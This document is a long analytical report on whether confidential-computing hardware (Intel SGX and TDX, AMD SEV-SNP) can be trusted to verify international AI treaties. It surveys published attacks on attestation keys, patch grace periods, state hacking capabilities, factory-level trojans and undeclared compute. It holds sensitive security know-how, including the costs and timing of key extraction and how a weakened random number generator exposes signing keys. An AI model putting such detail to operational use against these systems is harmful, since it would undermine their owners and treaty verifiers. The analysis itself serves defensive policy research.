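Van Schaik and colleagues used Foreshadow, by then four years old, to extract the attestation key from an unpatched Skylake laptop processor. They ran CyberLink's enclave outside SGX and used the key to forge a quote for it, and CyberLink's server sent it the disc keys. They then played an unmodified disc on a Linux computer without SGX.

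CyberLink had little prospect of fixing this. According to Unmitigated Risk, Intel had removed SGX from its eleventh- and twelfth-generation Core processors in 2021. PowerDVD's users therefore depended on older machines, many of which could no longer reach trusted status. The researchers suggested limiting the damage by giving small groups of customers different keys, so that CyberLink could trace a leaked film to one group and revoke that group's key.

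PowerDVD resembles a treaty more closely than a cloud service does, because SGX has to keep out the machine's owner. But CyberLink lost sales whenever it rejected a machine, whereas a treaty can oblige the prover to patch by a deadline. A verifier may still face similar political pressure to accept unpatched servers, because rejecting all of a country's unpatched servers at once would leave it with no attestations from that country until they were patched.

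### Twelve months of grace by default

Intel has since changed how verifiers learn about patches. At each TCB recovery, it publishes signed data that lists the versions it considers current. A verifier can ask for the "early" data, which Intel updates around the time of disclosure, or the "standard" data, which follows 12 months later. Verifiers get the standard data by default, as Intel forum moderator Scott_R_Intel explained in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*.

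Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* says that the recovery of 10 February 2026, which covered flaws in TDX, took effect in the early data that day but will not reach the standard data until 10 February 2027. Until then, a verifier using the standard data, which is the default, can rate a machine without those fixes as up to date.

The grace period, when old and new data overlap, once lasted at most six weeks, according to Beekman (2025) in *Act now*, a post for the security company Fortanix. It grew to six months for the March 2024 recovery and 12 months for the November 2024 one. Intel argues that immediate enforcement could deny service to a large share of users whose machines have not been updated.

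For 112 days after ÆPIC Leak became public in 2022, Intel's service gave verifiers no warning about unpatched machines. Verifiers that change the default setting can now often reject such machines as soon as a flaw becomes public, but those that keep it wait more than three times as long for a warning as they did for ÆPIC Leak.

Until April 2025, even a verifier trying to get the newest data could receive older data without noticing, because both versions had valid Intel signatures and nothing Intel signed showed which was the latest. Fortanix reported this in September 2024, and Intel responded by publishing a signed list of version numbers. A verifier should now check its data against that list.

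The verifier should also download the data directly. Intel describes how a data center owner can create its own grace period by keeping the old data in a local cache while it installs updates. This is convenient for a company checking its own servers, but it would let a treaty prover choose the standard the verifier uses to judge it.

Even the early data can come later than the patch. On 11 August 2026, Intel published a flaw in TDX on Xeon 6 processors that its own staff had found. It released microcode the same day but described the TCB recovery only as "planned". The wait may be short, because Intel used similar words about an earlier Xeon 6 flaw, which its guidance lists under the August 2025 recovery.

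A late TCB recovery also lets stolen keys work for longer. Intel issues new certificates at each recovery, so a verifier that requires the new versions will reject signatures made with a key stolen from an unpatched machine. Under the default setting, such a key could keep working for a year after disclosure, unless Intel learned of the theft and revoked it.

### Patches on a running machine

Fixes have become easier to install on servers. Some Intel fixes still require a BIOS update, but an operator can load many others while the machine runs, if the operating system or hypervisor supports this. Intel's guidance lists 16 advisories that affected fourth-generation Xeon processors in the recoveries from February 2024 to February 2026. Six required a BIOS update, eight required a new TDX Module, and two required microcode that the operating system can load.

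Swidowski and colleagues found that a TDX quote does not reflect new microcode until the operator restarts the enclave that signs it. Even then, a virtual machine that is already running gets no notification to request a new quote. They call this a "critical gap", because customers have to trust the cloud company to patch promptly. A treaty verifier should request new quotes frequently instead of relying on the one it received when the workload started.

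AMD leaves more of the decision to the verifier, which sets the lowest firmware version it will accept. Asad and colleagues explain that an AMD report contains several version numbers. One identifies the firmware that is running, and another identifies the version tied to the signing key, which can lag after an update while AMD makes the new certificates available. The verifier should apply its minimum to the key's version, although this may briefly exclude a machine that has already been patched. A third number sets the oldest firmware the machine can return to.

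AMD released a microcode patch for StackWarp in July 2025, about four months after the private report and six months before the method became public. A prover who had found the flaw independently could have used it throughout that time.

Revocation can also invalidate past evidence. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a scheme for certifying that a private computation produced a particular result, with certificates that are reused long after the computation has finished. The paper acknowledges that if the vendor later revokes the TCB version that produced a certificate, the certificate fails and someone has to run the computation again. This is a small burden for a software test, but repeating a 100-day AI training run could take another 100 days.

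A verifier could instead record the date it received each certificate and accept those issued before the flaw became public. But the prover may have known about the flaw earlier. At least two organizations knew of ÆPIC Leak 247 days before it was disclosed.

### Which flaws vendors could fix

Whether a flaw can be patched depends mainly on what kind of flaw it is. Van Schaik and colleagues sorted 26 types of attack on SGX by who had to respond, assigning 15 to enclave developers, 10 to Intel and one to neither. Developers had to deal with attacks that exploit the enclave's own code or memory accesses, and Intel with most of those that read data out of the processor or disturb its operation.

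The table below applies a similar division to the main hardware generations, based on researchers' papers and vendors' advisories. Not every attack works on every processor in its row. The table includes a few attacks not yet described. Platypus inferred keys from the power readings that Intel processors provide to software. MMIO Stale Data, disclosed in 2022, leaked old data from buffers much as MDS did. TDXRay, from 2026, reconstructed users' prompts to a language model inside a TDX virtual machine by monitoring which parts of the cache the model's text-processing code used.

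| Hardware | Fixed by microcode or firmware | Left to developers | Fixed only in new silicon, if at all | Declared out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Skylake to Comet Lake | Foreshadow, MDS, CacheOut, CrossTalk, MMIO Stale Data, Plundervolt, Platypus, Downfall | Page tracing, single-stepping, SgxPectre, LVI | None listed | VoltPillager |
| Intel third-generation Xeon (Ice Lake) | ÆPIC Leak, MMIO Stale Data, Downfall | Page tracing, single-stepping | None listed | WireTap, Battering RAM |
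| Intel fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon, Xeon 6 | Flaws in TDX 1.5, TDXdown's single-stepping | StumbleStepping, TDXRay | None listed | TEE.fail |
| AMD EPYC, Zen 1 and Zen 2 | None listed | Page tracing | SEVered, theft of the fixed attestation key, voltage glitches | None listed |
| AMD EPYC, Zen 3 (Milan) | CacheWarp, StackWarp, EntrySign, BadRAM, RMPocalypse | Page tracing, single-stepping | CipherLeaks, BadFuse, voltage glitches | Battering RAM |
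| AMD EPYC, Zen 4 and Zen 5 | StackWarp | Page tracing, single-stepping | CipherLeaks, on models without Ciphertext Hiding | TEE.fail |

Some of the microcode fixes also required the owner to turn off hyperthreading. TDXRay is listed under developers because Intel generally leaves it to them to address leaks through memory access patterns.

Unmitigated Risk reports that in March 2026 a researcher named Ermolov extracted a root SGX key from Gemini Lake, a low-power Intel processor outside these generations. The case belongs in the silicon column because the key is in the chip's fuses, where no update can replace it.

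Only the flaws in the first column have all five dates. Those in the last two columns may never have a fifth, because the vendor has no patched version to require. A verifier then has to exclude the processor model or protect the machine in some other way. For the flaws left to developers, the verifier can set its own timetable, since it can repair its software and reject the old version's measurement.

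An old processor eventually stops passing attestation, just as one with an unfixable flaw does. Once a processor reaches the end of its servicing lifetime, Intel stops assessing it for vulnerabilities. From the next TCB recovery on, it gets no positive attestation result under the newest data. Before that, there can be a period when Intel no longer provides updates to the general market but may sell them. A long-lasting treaty would have to settle who pays for extended support and when the prover must replace its servers.

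### Whether the rate is falling

At first sight, the SGX survey suggests that newer processors have fewer flaws. Of the nine groups of flaws that it matched to processor generations, eight affected Skylake (2015), four affected Comet Lake (2020) and two affected Rocket Lake (2021). If newer processors did have fewer flaws, a verifier could expect the problem to shrink as old machines were retired.

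But Skylake had been available to researchers for about seven years and Rocket Lake for about one. Dividing the number of flaws by those years gives 1.1 per year for Skylake and 2 per year for Rocket Lake, which reverses the ranking. This calculation is also crude, because a new processor can go on sale with flaws that researchers had already found in its predecessors. Downfall, published the year after the survey, described another flaw in most of the processor generations the survey covered.

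Intel's guidance allows a similar count for current servers. It lists 24 advisories in five TCB recoveries between February 2024 and February 2026.

| Processor | Advisories that affected it |
|---|---|
| Third-generation Xeon | 4 |
| Fourth-generation Xeon | 16 |
| Fifth-generation Xeon | 11 |
| Xeon 6 with efficiency cores | 10 |
| Xeon 6 with performance cores (Granite Rapids) | 6 |

The oldest processor has the fewest advisories because it supports SGX but not TDX. Half of the 16 advisories for the fourth generation required a new TDX Module. Later generations have fewer advisories, but they have also been on sale for less time.

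There is no clear decline over time either. Intel's recoveries covered 12 advisories in 2024 and 10 in 2025. The February 2026 recovery covered two, both for TDX. In August, Intel disclosed more TDX flaws, including a group that Intel (2026) rated high severity. For AMD, seven of the 13 attacks compared earlier date from 2025 or 2026.

Kisand and Randmets's overview of SGX and TDX attacks, which lists the additions in each edition, provides another rough check. The four editions from December 2021 to February 2025 each added two to four entries, with the most in the last. That edition was also the first to cover TDX, so part of the increase reflects a wider scope.

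The kinds of flaws found have changed more than their number. From 2018 to 2020, many exposed enclave data through the processor's caches and buffers. Many recent Intel advisories concern the TDX Module and the firmware that checks a machine's configuration. Intel can replace the module more easily than it can change a cache, but these components also separate a virtual machine from its host, so a single error in them can expose everything in the virtual machine.

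### Research attention and real weakness

A long list of known flaws may mean that a design is weak or that many people have examined it. Engineers from Google and Intel spent nine months reviewing TDX. They considered 81 possible lines of attack, confirmed 10 security problems and made five further changes as a precaution. The later review of TDX 1.5 found five more vulnerabilities. If nobody had reviewed a competing product with similar flaws, its record would have shown none of them, and its users would have been less safe.

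Researchers also choose targets that they can buy and understand. Fabricked, for instance, abandoned its analysis of Intel's equivalent of the AMD mechanism, which is undocumented. SGX was available in ordinary laptops for years, and Intel's removal of it from client processors probably reduced the number of people who can experiment with it cheaply. That could lower the number of flaws found without making the remaining products safer.

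But attention only reveals flaws that already exist, and there are reasons to expect many in these designs. Unmitigated Risk argues that the problem is structural, because vendors sold technology for a purpose it was not made for. SGX was meant to protect films from the owner of a desktop computer, but cloud companies used it on servers that several customers share. TDX and SEV-SNP were designed for the cloud but still share caches and other resources with the host.

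This argument explains many of the cloud attacks, but the PowerDVD breach weakens it, because there SGX failed at the job that, on this account, Intel had designed it to do. Moving SGX to the cloud therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Under a treaty the owner is again the adversary, but verifiers should not expect SGX to do better just because it has returned to its original purpose.

The counts also depend on what people count. The SGX survey treats MDS as one flaw, although MDS includes three named attacks. Intel's two advisories of February 2026 cover five numbered vulnerabilities. WireTap, Battering RAM and StumbleStepping have no CVE from Intel, so a tally of CVEs would leave out all three, two of which can expose attestation keys. A flaw that leaks a few bits counts the same as BadFuse, which lets an attacker forge any report from a Milan processor.

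Even a perfect count of published flaws would not show how many remain undiscovered. Suppose researchers have found eight of the 10 flaws in one processor and four of the 40 in another. The second has 36 undiscovered flaws and the first has two, although the first looks twice as bad by the published count.

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many they catch both times. The same method could be applied to flaws. If two teams search independently and find n₁ and n₂ flaws, with m in common, the estimated total is

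N ≈ n₁·n₂ / m.

If two teams each find 10 flaws in a processor and five of them are the same, the estimated total is 20, of which the teams have found 15. If only one is the same, the estimated total is 100, and 81 remain unfound. The estimate is usually too low, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones. A treaty body could commission two reviews of each processor it considered accepting, and give both teams the same time and access to the vendor's documents.

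## What published breaks say about what states can do

Comparing the findings of two review teams works only if both teams report what they find. A state that plans to cheat will keep its discoveries secret, so a verifier has to estimate the state's abilities from other evidence. Published attacks set a minimum for that estimate, because a state can break any processor that a university team has broken.

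### The lower-bound argument

This minimum depends on four premises:

1. The state can learn the method. Researchers publish papers and often code, and a state can hire people with the same training.
2. It can buy the equipment, which for the interposer attacks that forged attestations cost less than $1,000.
3. It owns the same processors.
4. It has the access that the attack requires, such as control of the hypervisor, the boot firmware or the memory slots.

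The first three hold for almost any state that runs large data centers. The fourth holds until inspectors restrict what the prover can do with its own machines. A patch can also stop a particular attack, so the minimum applies to a given machine on a given date. Where no patch is possible, as with the theft of the root seed from AMD's Milan processors, the minimum lasts as long as the chip stays in use.

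States also have more money and staff than universities, no duty to publish, and influence over suppliers. These advantages suggest that states can do more than the published record shows, but we can't infer how much more. An outsider couldn't distinguish a state that only copies published attacks from one that knows of ten secret flaws. A verifier who defends only against published attacks assumes that the prover has found none of its own.

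### Reported work on Apple's keys

Some evidence of what states can do comes from classified documents that Edward Snowden leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The Intercept (2015) used them to describe the Trusted Computing Base Jamboree, a secret annual conference on defeating the security of commercial devices. The CIA sponsored the conference, which first met in 2006.

In 2011, two teams of researchers presented ways to extract the Group ID key from Apple's A4 processor. This key is the same in every device with that processor model and decrypts the device's system software. One team proposed measuring the chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions during encryption to recover the key. The other proposed taking the chip apart and extracting the key physically. Intel and AMD do not claim to protect their server products against attacks of this kind.

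The documents do not show whether either method worked. One abstract describes what the key would make possible "if successful". The evidence is stronger for the TPM chips that hold BitLocker's encryption keys, because researchers at the 2010 meeting claimed they could extract those keys.

A classified budget also describes the Analysis of Target Systems Project, which had $35 million and more than 200 staff in 2012. It was supposed to develop new capabilities against 50 commercial security products by the end of 2013. Few, if any, university groups in this field work on that scale.

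One remark in the documents suggests that the gap between states and the public was small in at least one area. The 2011 presenters wrote that US intelligence agencies were "highly dependent on a very small number of security flaws" in Apple's products, many of them already public. They were promoting a new method, so they had a reason to stress how few flaws the agencies could use. The documents are also more than a decade old and concern only the United States and its partners.

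### Operation Triangulation

A more recent case involved hardware features that Apple had never documented. In 2023, the Russian security company Kaspersky announced that someone had hacked the iPhones of several dozen of its employees. The operation had gone undetected for years, according to Fortune (2023).

Kaspersky researchers Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023) analyzed the attack and named it Operation Triangulation. It began with an invisible iMessage attachment and used four previously unknown flaws. One let the attackers bypass a hardware protection that stops an attacker from altering sensitive parts of the operating system's memory, even after gaining access to the rest. The attackers wrote the data, its destination and a short check value to certain hardware registers, and the chip then wrote the data to memory without applying the protection.

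The researchers found no mention of most of these registers in Apple's firmware or published source code. They worked out that the registers belonged to the graphics processor's control circuits. Another researcher later showed that the check value was an error-correcting code, which suggests that engineers had built the feature to test the cache. Larin and colleagues could not tell whether the attackers had learned all this by experiment, from a leak or from someone inside a supplier. To find it by experiment, the attackers would have had to discover the feature, the purpose of each register and the correct order of steps.

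StackWarp exploited a similar weakness in AMD's processors, an undocumented configuration bit, and its discoverers published it. The attackers behind Triangulation also found undocumented features, but they used them in secret. Triangulation was a remote attack on phones, so it is only indirect evidence about attestation keys in servers.

The evidence that a state was responsible is substantial but incomplete:

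- Russia's security service, the FSB, blamed US intelligence and accused Apple of cooperating. *Russia says US hacked thousands of iPhones in spy plot; Apple denies* reports that it gave no evidence of Apple's involvement. In The Record's *Russia accuses US of hacking thousands of Apple devices*, a foreign-policy expert calls such accusations "quasi-attribution" because they lack technical detail. The NSA declined to comment.
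- Kaspersky's *Coruna* (2026) links the attack to Coruna, a kit for hacking iPhones that Google and the security company iVerify described in March 2026. One of the kit's five kernel exploits is an updated version of the one in Triangulation, and all five share code. Kaspersky does not name a state.
- Two former employees of the US military contractor L3Harris told TechCrunch that its hacking division had developed at least part of Coruna, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026). Franceschi-Bicchierai, the TechCrunch reporter, attributes the claim that Triangulation used the kit to a single source, who also said that L3Harris built it for governments in the Five Eyes alliance of English-speaking countries.

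The Coruna tools later reached Russian spies and Chinese criminals. It remains unclear how they leaked, according to *TechCrunch*, as cited by Pixel Envy. A treaty verifier cannot count on such leaks, and this one came years after the tools came into use.

### How long a secret flaw stays secret

A secret flaw is useful to a state only until someone else finds it. In RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 exploits that a private group had developed for software flaws then unknown to the public. The flaws remained unknown to the public for an average of 6.9 years, though a quarter became public in less than 1.5 years and a quarter took more than 9.5. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the collection.

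If that rate stayed constant, the share still secret after t years would be

(1 − 0.057)ᵗ.

At a rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, a state would still have about 75% of its flaws after five years, or seven or eight out of ten. The true rate is probably higher, because the study could not count flaws that another government had found and kept secret.

The study covered ordinary software, and a state's lead could be longer or shorter for processors. Fewer people can analyze a processor, and Downfall went unreported for years even though many researchers were testing the affected chips. But researchers often work on the same idea once it becomes known. Two teams attacked SGX by lowering the processor's voltage at about the same time in 2019, and WireTap and Battering RAM both appeared in 2025. A state's lead is probably shortest in areas popular with academics, and longer where the research requires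 a vendor's internal documents or an expensive laboratory.

### Vendors and their keys

A state may not need a flaw if it can get the vendor's help or steal its keys. Academics cannot order a company to hand over its keys, and they would break the law if they stole them. Governments have tried both compulsion and theft. According to The Intercept, the FBI called for a law that would make companies design their products so that agencies could read users' communications, and China tried to make technology companies install backdoors. US and British agencies broke into the networks of Gemalto, the largest maker of SIM cards, and stole encryption keys in bulk.

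Three kinds of vendor secret would let a prover forge attestations:

| Secret | What the prover could do with it | What the verifier could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Key that signs certificates | Certify an attestation key for a chip that does not exist | A certificate for a chip missing from the verifier's list |
| Stored copies of chips' root keys | Sign as a real, declared chip | Nothing in the signature |
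| Key that signs firmware | Make a real chip run altered firmware | A changed hash, if the report includes one |

The second is the hardest to detect. Intel keeps copies of the root keys for its single-package servers, so one theft from its database could expose many machines without anyone touching them. In the third, a cooperative vendor could sign altered firmware under the usual version number. AMD's attestation reports identify the security processor's firmware by that number, so the report would look normal.

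These risks depend on who the prover is. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American companies, so the United States could compel them more easily than China could, which also makes it harder for the United States to convince China that it has not done so. Gloria Z argues that relying only on vendors from one country is probably unacceptable in a treaty. A verifier could require signatures from several vendors' hardware, but this helps only if no single government can influence all the vendors.

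Gloria Z also mentions physically unclonable functions, which are circuits that derive a key from random differences between individual chips. The vendor would then have no stored key to hand over, although it could still certify a false one. Inspectors could guard against this by recording each chip's public key when they first examine the chip and rejecting any other key the vendor later certifies.

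### Changes made at the factory

A state with access to a chip's design, manufacturing or packaging could weaken the chip before anyone attests to it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers this the most serious threat from states. Such a change can affect an entire production run.

Such changes can be very small. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) describes one that alters only the dopants, the impurities that determine how each transistor behaves, and leaves the wiring and the number of transistors the same. In a design based on Intel's random number generator, this reduced the unpredictability of the output from 128 bits to as little as 32, and the output still passed standard statistical tests.

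Weakening the generator this way would be enough to expose a signing key. Suppose a program takes the secret number k for an ECDSA signature from the weakened generator. Someone who knows about the change has only 2³², or about 4.3 billion, values of k to try. Each value gives a candidate private key, which the attacker can check against the public key. An ordinary computer could find the key from a single signature, and nobody would have to open the server.

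The researchers worked from a design and did not alter Intel's chips. Sugawara and colleagues showed in 2014 that an electron microscope can reveal such changes, but the examination destroys the chip, so an inspector could test only a sample. If 1% of the chips contain the change and the inspector examines n of them, the chance of including at least one altered chip is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 95% for n = 300. The inspector would also need a trustworthy design to compare the chips with, and vendors do not publish their designs.

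Few states could make such a change. Ansari notes that as of 2023, TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominated the production of advanced processors. A state without influence over any of them would have to intervene later, for example during packaging, or use chips it made itself, which a verifier would have much less reason to trust.

### Whether an attack can scale

Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers. Commercial actors mostly look for weaknesses in firmware and licensing checks. Well-resourced non-state groups may also measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage. States can open chips, probe their circuits and edit them with a focused ion beam. But Ansari argues that even a highly capable state could not realistically do this to thousands of chips one by one.

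That is a good argument against invasive attacks, and it should reassure a verifier whose design forces the prover to use them, but current server processors don't force this. Other published attacks get the same keys for less money, and a state can choose any of them. VoltPillager and the attack on AMD's security processor used equipment costing less than $50, although Ansari places voltage attacks in the second tier. Extracting Milan's root seed takes only software, so an administrator could automate it across many servers.

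If the verifier accepts any certified key, the prover needs to extract only one. If the verifier also checks keys against a list of declared chips, the prover must extract a separate key for each machine it wants to misrepresent, which makes cheating harder, but perhaps not hard enough. Suppose a data center has 10,000 GPUs in 1,250 servers of eight. WireTap took less than 45 minutes per machine. At that speed, one team would need up to 39 days of continuous work to attack every server, and ten teams would need about four, plus the time to open the servers and fit the devices. To hide 1% of the GPUs, one team would need to attack only 13 servers, which would take under 10 hours at the same speed.

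If inspectors also guard the servers, the prover has to open each one under observation, and each attempt adds to the risk of getting caught.

### Attacks under inspection

University researchers can restart a machine as often as they like and can risk damaging it. Nearly all the voltage glitches against AMD's security processor failed. That didn't matter in a laboratory, but in a monitored data center it could mean hundreds of suspicious restarts. Inspectors might also notice an open case, a broken seal or an interposer in a memory slot.

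Ansari therefore proposes tamper-evident hardware as the standard for treaties. Any attack should leave evidence that inspectors can find later, much as nuclear inspectors look for signs of diversion. Such evidence can deter a covert adversary, who cheats only when the risk of detection is low.

Inspection does not help much against attacks that the prover finished before inspections began. A state could extract every server's key in the months before a treaty takes effect, remove the equipment it used, and then let inspectors seal the machines. Intel servers with several processors generate their root keys at random, so the verifier could try to require that new keys be generated under observation. AMD fixes the root seed in fuses, so the verifier would have to ask for new processors and keep them under guard from delivery.

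Software attacks such as Fabricked also leave seals intact, and a prover that has practiced on undeclared machines may need only one attempt on a declared machine. Ansari's tamper-evident standard therefore needs a counterpart for firmware, such as a record that lists every restart and update and that the prover cannot edit.

### AI-assisted flaw discovery

By 2026, AI systems could search large bodies of code for security flaws with little human help. This raises the minimum that published attacks set for what states can do, because smaller teams can find and publish attacks that once took specialists months. AI probably also makes states more capable, but outsiders cannot see by how much.

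For software that vendors can replace, such as Intel's TDX Module, defenders may gain more from AI than attackers do. The vendor has the source code and internal documents, can search for flaws before release, and can remove a flaw from every machine that installs the update. If many groups run similar AI systems on the same code, they are likely to find many of the same flaws. If this raised the yearly rate of rediscovery from 5.7% to 30%, a state that started with ten secret flaws would have about two left after five years, instead of seven or eight.

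AI tools can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what a patch fixed, so an attack may be ready soon after the patch appears. Attackers then have more time to use it before the patch is enforced, which makes Intel's default grace period of 12 months more dangerous.

AI tools may also make secrecy less effective at protecting hardware. Larin and colleagues note that hardware is much harder to reverse-engineer than software and that its security often depends on obscurity. If AI makes reverse engineering easier, more groups, including states that want to exploit undocumented components, will be able to examine them.

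Discovering a flaw in chips already in use may help only the attacker, because some flaws can't be patched. No update can repair Milan's permanent startup code or add fresh encryption to a server's memory controller. Vendors can use AI to search their next designs for flaws before production, but replacing the installed processors would take years.

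## What a broken enclave would let a treaty party do

How much a broken enclave harms a treaty depends on what the treaty uses it for. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for verifying international AI agreements. Four include verification mechanisms built into the chip, and three include re-running workloads that the prover has declared. All of these also list on-site inspectors. Enclaves could do four jobs in such schemes.

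### The four jobs

The simplest use of an enclave in verification is to identify the model or code that a machine is running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method in which the enclave hashes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) together with the code that runs them, and signs the hash with the chip's private key. An inspector can then check that the hash from the safety evaluation matches the one from the deployed system, without seeing the weights. To link the model to its training, the verifier can re-run part of the training and hash the weights that result.

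An enclave could also run an evaluation when the developer won't release the weights and the evaluator won't release the test questions. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype built on Amazon's cloud. Both sides check the enclave's attestation, then send it their files, encrypted so that no one else can open them. The enclave runs the tests and publishes an overall score, signed together with hashes of the model, the test code and the questions.

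The prototype ran about 100 times slower than a GPU, and the researchers had to compress the model to fit its limited memory. The compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for an uncompressed version on a GPU. A treaty verifier would have to allow for such a gap, because testing a compressed model understates what the full model can do. The researchers expect a version that uses GPUs to be much faster and not to need compression.

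The third job is to keep a log of computation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that chips sign a certificate for each workload, stating, for example, that a particular model came from particular code and data. The verifier can then total the declared chip-hours and check that too few are left unaccounted for to allow a violation.

Because a declaration may be false, the verifier may also want to repeat a sample of the declared work and compare the results. The sample would contain the prover's models and data, so Gloria Z suggests repeating the work inside a confidential virtual machine.

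### What fails in each job

The table shows what a treaty party could do if an enclave failed to keep its contents secret (confidentiality), if it failed to run its program unaltered (integrity), or if its attestation key leaked. The prover gains from everything in the last two columns.

| Treaty use | Confidentiality lost | Integrity lost | Attestation key lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the model or code | Verifier gets the weights and users' data | Prover alters the software after its measurement | Report names a model that is not running |
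| Evaluate a model privately | Verifier gets the weights; prover gets the test questions | Prover changes the model's answers or the score | Signed score for a test that never ran |
| Sign compute logs | Verifier learns what the prover computes and when | Log omits or understates some work | Invented log |
| Re-run sampled work | Verifier gets the models, code and data in the sample | False declaration passes the comparison | Signed match for a re-run that never happened |

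Who can exploit a leak depends largely on where the machine is. A prover that breaks an enclave in its own data center already has the model's weights, so it gains only what the verifier put in the enclave, such as test questions. If those questions measure dangerous abilities, the prover could train its model to fail them.

If the evaluation runs on the verifier's machine, the verifier has the physical access that the memory-bus attacks require. Baker and colleagues suggest that a prover can protect its weights by restricting the test program to very little output, such as "pass" or "fail". That restriction doesn't stop a verifier from reading a broken enclave's memory directly.

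Compute logs need trustworthy GPUs as well as a trustworthy host processor. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) considers a machine whose host has a working TEE but whose GPU is untrusted. The host can issue challenges and record the answers, but it cannot ensure the GPU behaves correctly. If the host and the GPU's firmware are both untrusted, remote attestation fails. The verifier can still measure how long the GPU takes to solve puzzles, but the paper treats these timings only as rough signs of use.

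A verifier could also compare the log with the chip's performance counters, as Gloria Z suggests. More detailed counters would make false logs easier to catch, but they would also reveal more about the prover's work, as CounterSEVeillance showed.

### Which attacks cause which failure

Known attacks have caused all three kinds of failure. CipherLeaks and TDXRay exposed data inside confidential virtual machines but did not let the attacker forge a report. SIGY and StackWarp changed what protected software did after it started. TEE.fail and BadFuse exposed secrets that let an attacker forge reports for software that never ran.

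A confidentiality failure can also let an attacker forge attestations if it exposes the attestation key, as Foreshadow, SGAxe and ÆPIC Leak did. A verifier therefore can't treat a flaw as only a privacy problem until it knows that the flaw doesn't affect the enclave that signs attestations.

Someone with a stolen key could also frame an honest prover by signing a report of a violation that never happened. A government that obtained a chip's key from the vendor could do this without going near the data center.

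### Why leaks and forgeries differ

Nobody can undo a leak of model weights, because the thief can copy them and the owner cannot find and delete every copy. Patching the enclave or revoking its key protects only later secrets, as with Secret Network.

A forged report, by contrast, can be tested again and again, and power records, a whistleblower or a re-run of the work may later contradict it. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for verification between rival states, relies on such later testing. The prover gives the verifier hashes of its network traffic and stores the traffic itself. The verifier can later demand random portions for analysis inside a secure facility, using software that did not exist when the prover made the record. A cheating prover would therefore have to invent records without knowing what tests they must pass.

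Exposure may still come too late. If a state uses forged logs to hide the training of a prohibited model, discovering the forgery a year later doesn't remove the model. The prover may also deny having cheated. According to the draft, a failed check does not show whether cheating or a technical fault caused it. If the hardware has known flaws, the prover can also claim that someone stole its key.

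The difference also affects how many kinds of TEE a treaty should use. Schnabl and colleagues note that running the same evaluation on several kinds makes the result more trustworthy but the secrets less safe, because one broken TEE can leak them. Suppose that each of three designs has a 20% chance of being broken, independently of the others, and that the verifier accepts a score only if all three agree. Then

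chance that a forger can succeed = 0.2³ = 0.8%

chance that a thief can succeed = 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%.

With one design, both chances would be 20%. Using several designs would therefore suit a log that contains only the prover's own data and stays in the prover's data center, but it would be a poor choice for evaluating one state's model on another state's machines.

### What a perfect enclave would miss

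Even an unbreakable enclave attests only to its own contents. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes the prover's task as showing that no undeclared workloads ran on a cluster. An attestation from one virtual machine doesn't show this, because the hypervisor can start another that reports nothing.

In Gloria Z's example of a data center with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, an undeclared 1% amounts to 10¹⁷ operations per second. The time to reach the proposed treaty's threshold of 10²⁴ operations is

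10²⁴ / 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

This assumes the GPUs run at full speed. At 40% of full speed, the work would take about 289 days. But a state with ten such data centers could take 1% from each and finish in under 12 days at full speed, if it could split the training among them without losing efficiency. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume that such distributed training will work with little loss, so that their proposals do not depend on it failing.

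Over a year, the data center could perform about 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so 10²⁴ is about 0.3% of its capacity. A method that can account for the data center's work only to within 1% would be too coarse by itself to detect that amount.

Baker and colleagues propose to close this gap on declared chips with secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software would issue a certificate for everything the chip ran, so the prover could not simply leave out a workload. It would still have to recognize models and data that the prover had disguised, which the researchers list as an unsolved problem.

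The measurement can also omit settings that affect how the software behaves. Gloria Z cites a security audit of WhatsApp's private AI system in which the company Trail of Bits emphasized such settings. A prover could change one of them without breaking the enclave or changing the hash. Gloria Z considers this perhaps the most likely way for attestation to fail.

Chips that the prover never declares produce no attestations. In the example, the undeclared 1% equals the output of 100 GPUs, and a state could instead hide that many in another building. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centers above 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100s, but might miss smaller ones. They also cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It matched only 15% of the total to specific facilities,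 though it was looking only for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the computation needed for a violation falls, finding hidden chips will become unworkable before monitoring declared chips does.

### Are commercial enclaves good enough?

Scher and Thiergart, Baker and colleagues, Ansari, and Gloria Z all doubt that current commercial hardware could withstand attack by a state. They differ on how much security a treaty needs and how soon hardware could provide it.

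Scher and Thiergart point out that Nvidia did not design its confidential mode to resist advanced physical attacks, and they say that AI chips have had too little real-world testing. The interposer attacks of 2025 supported their concern about physical access, at least for the host processors that GPU attestation relies on. If existing chips have unfixable flaws, Scher and Thiergart expect secure evaluations to take several years to develop. Until then, inspectors with access to the code could do some of the same work.

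Baker and colleagues' scheme for on-chip verification appears less demanding. It requires only secure boot that the prover cannot secretly disable. Confidential computing would help but is not essential. However, they consider secure boot most promising if the chip also has a private key that the prover cannot read without leaving traces. Attackers have extracted the private keys of current server processors using software or removable devices, so those processors would not meet this condition without additional physical monitoring.

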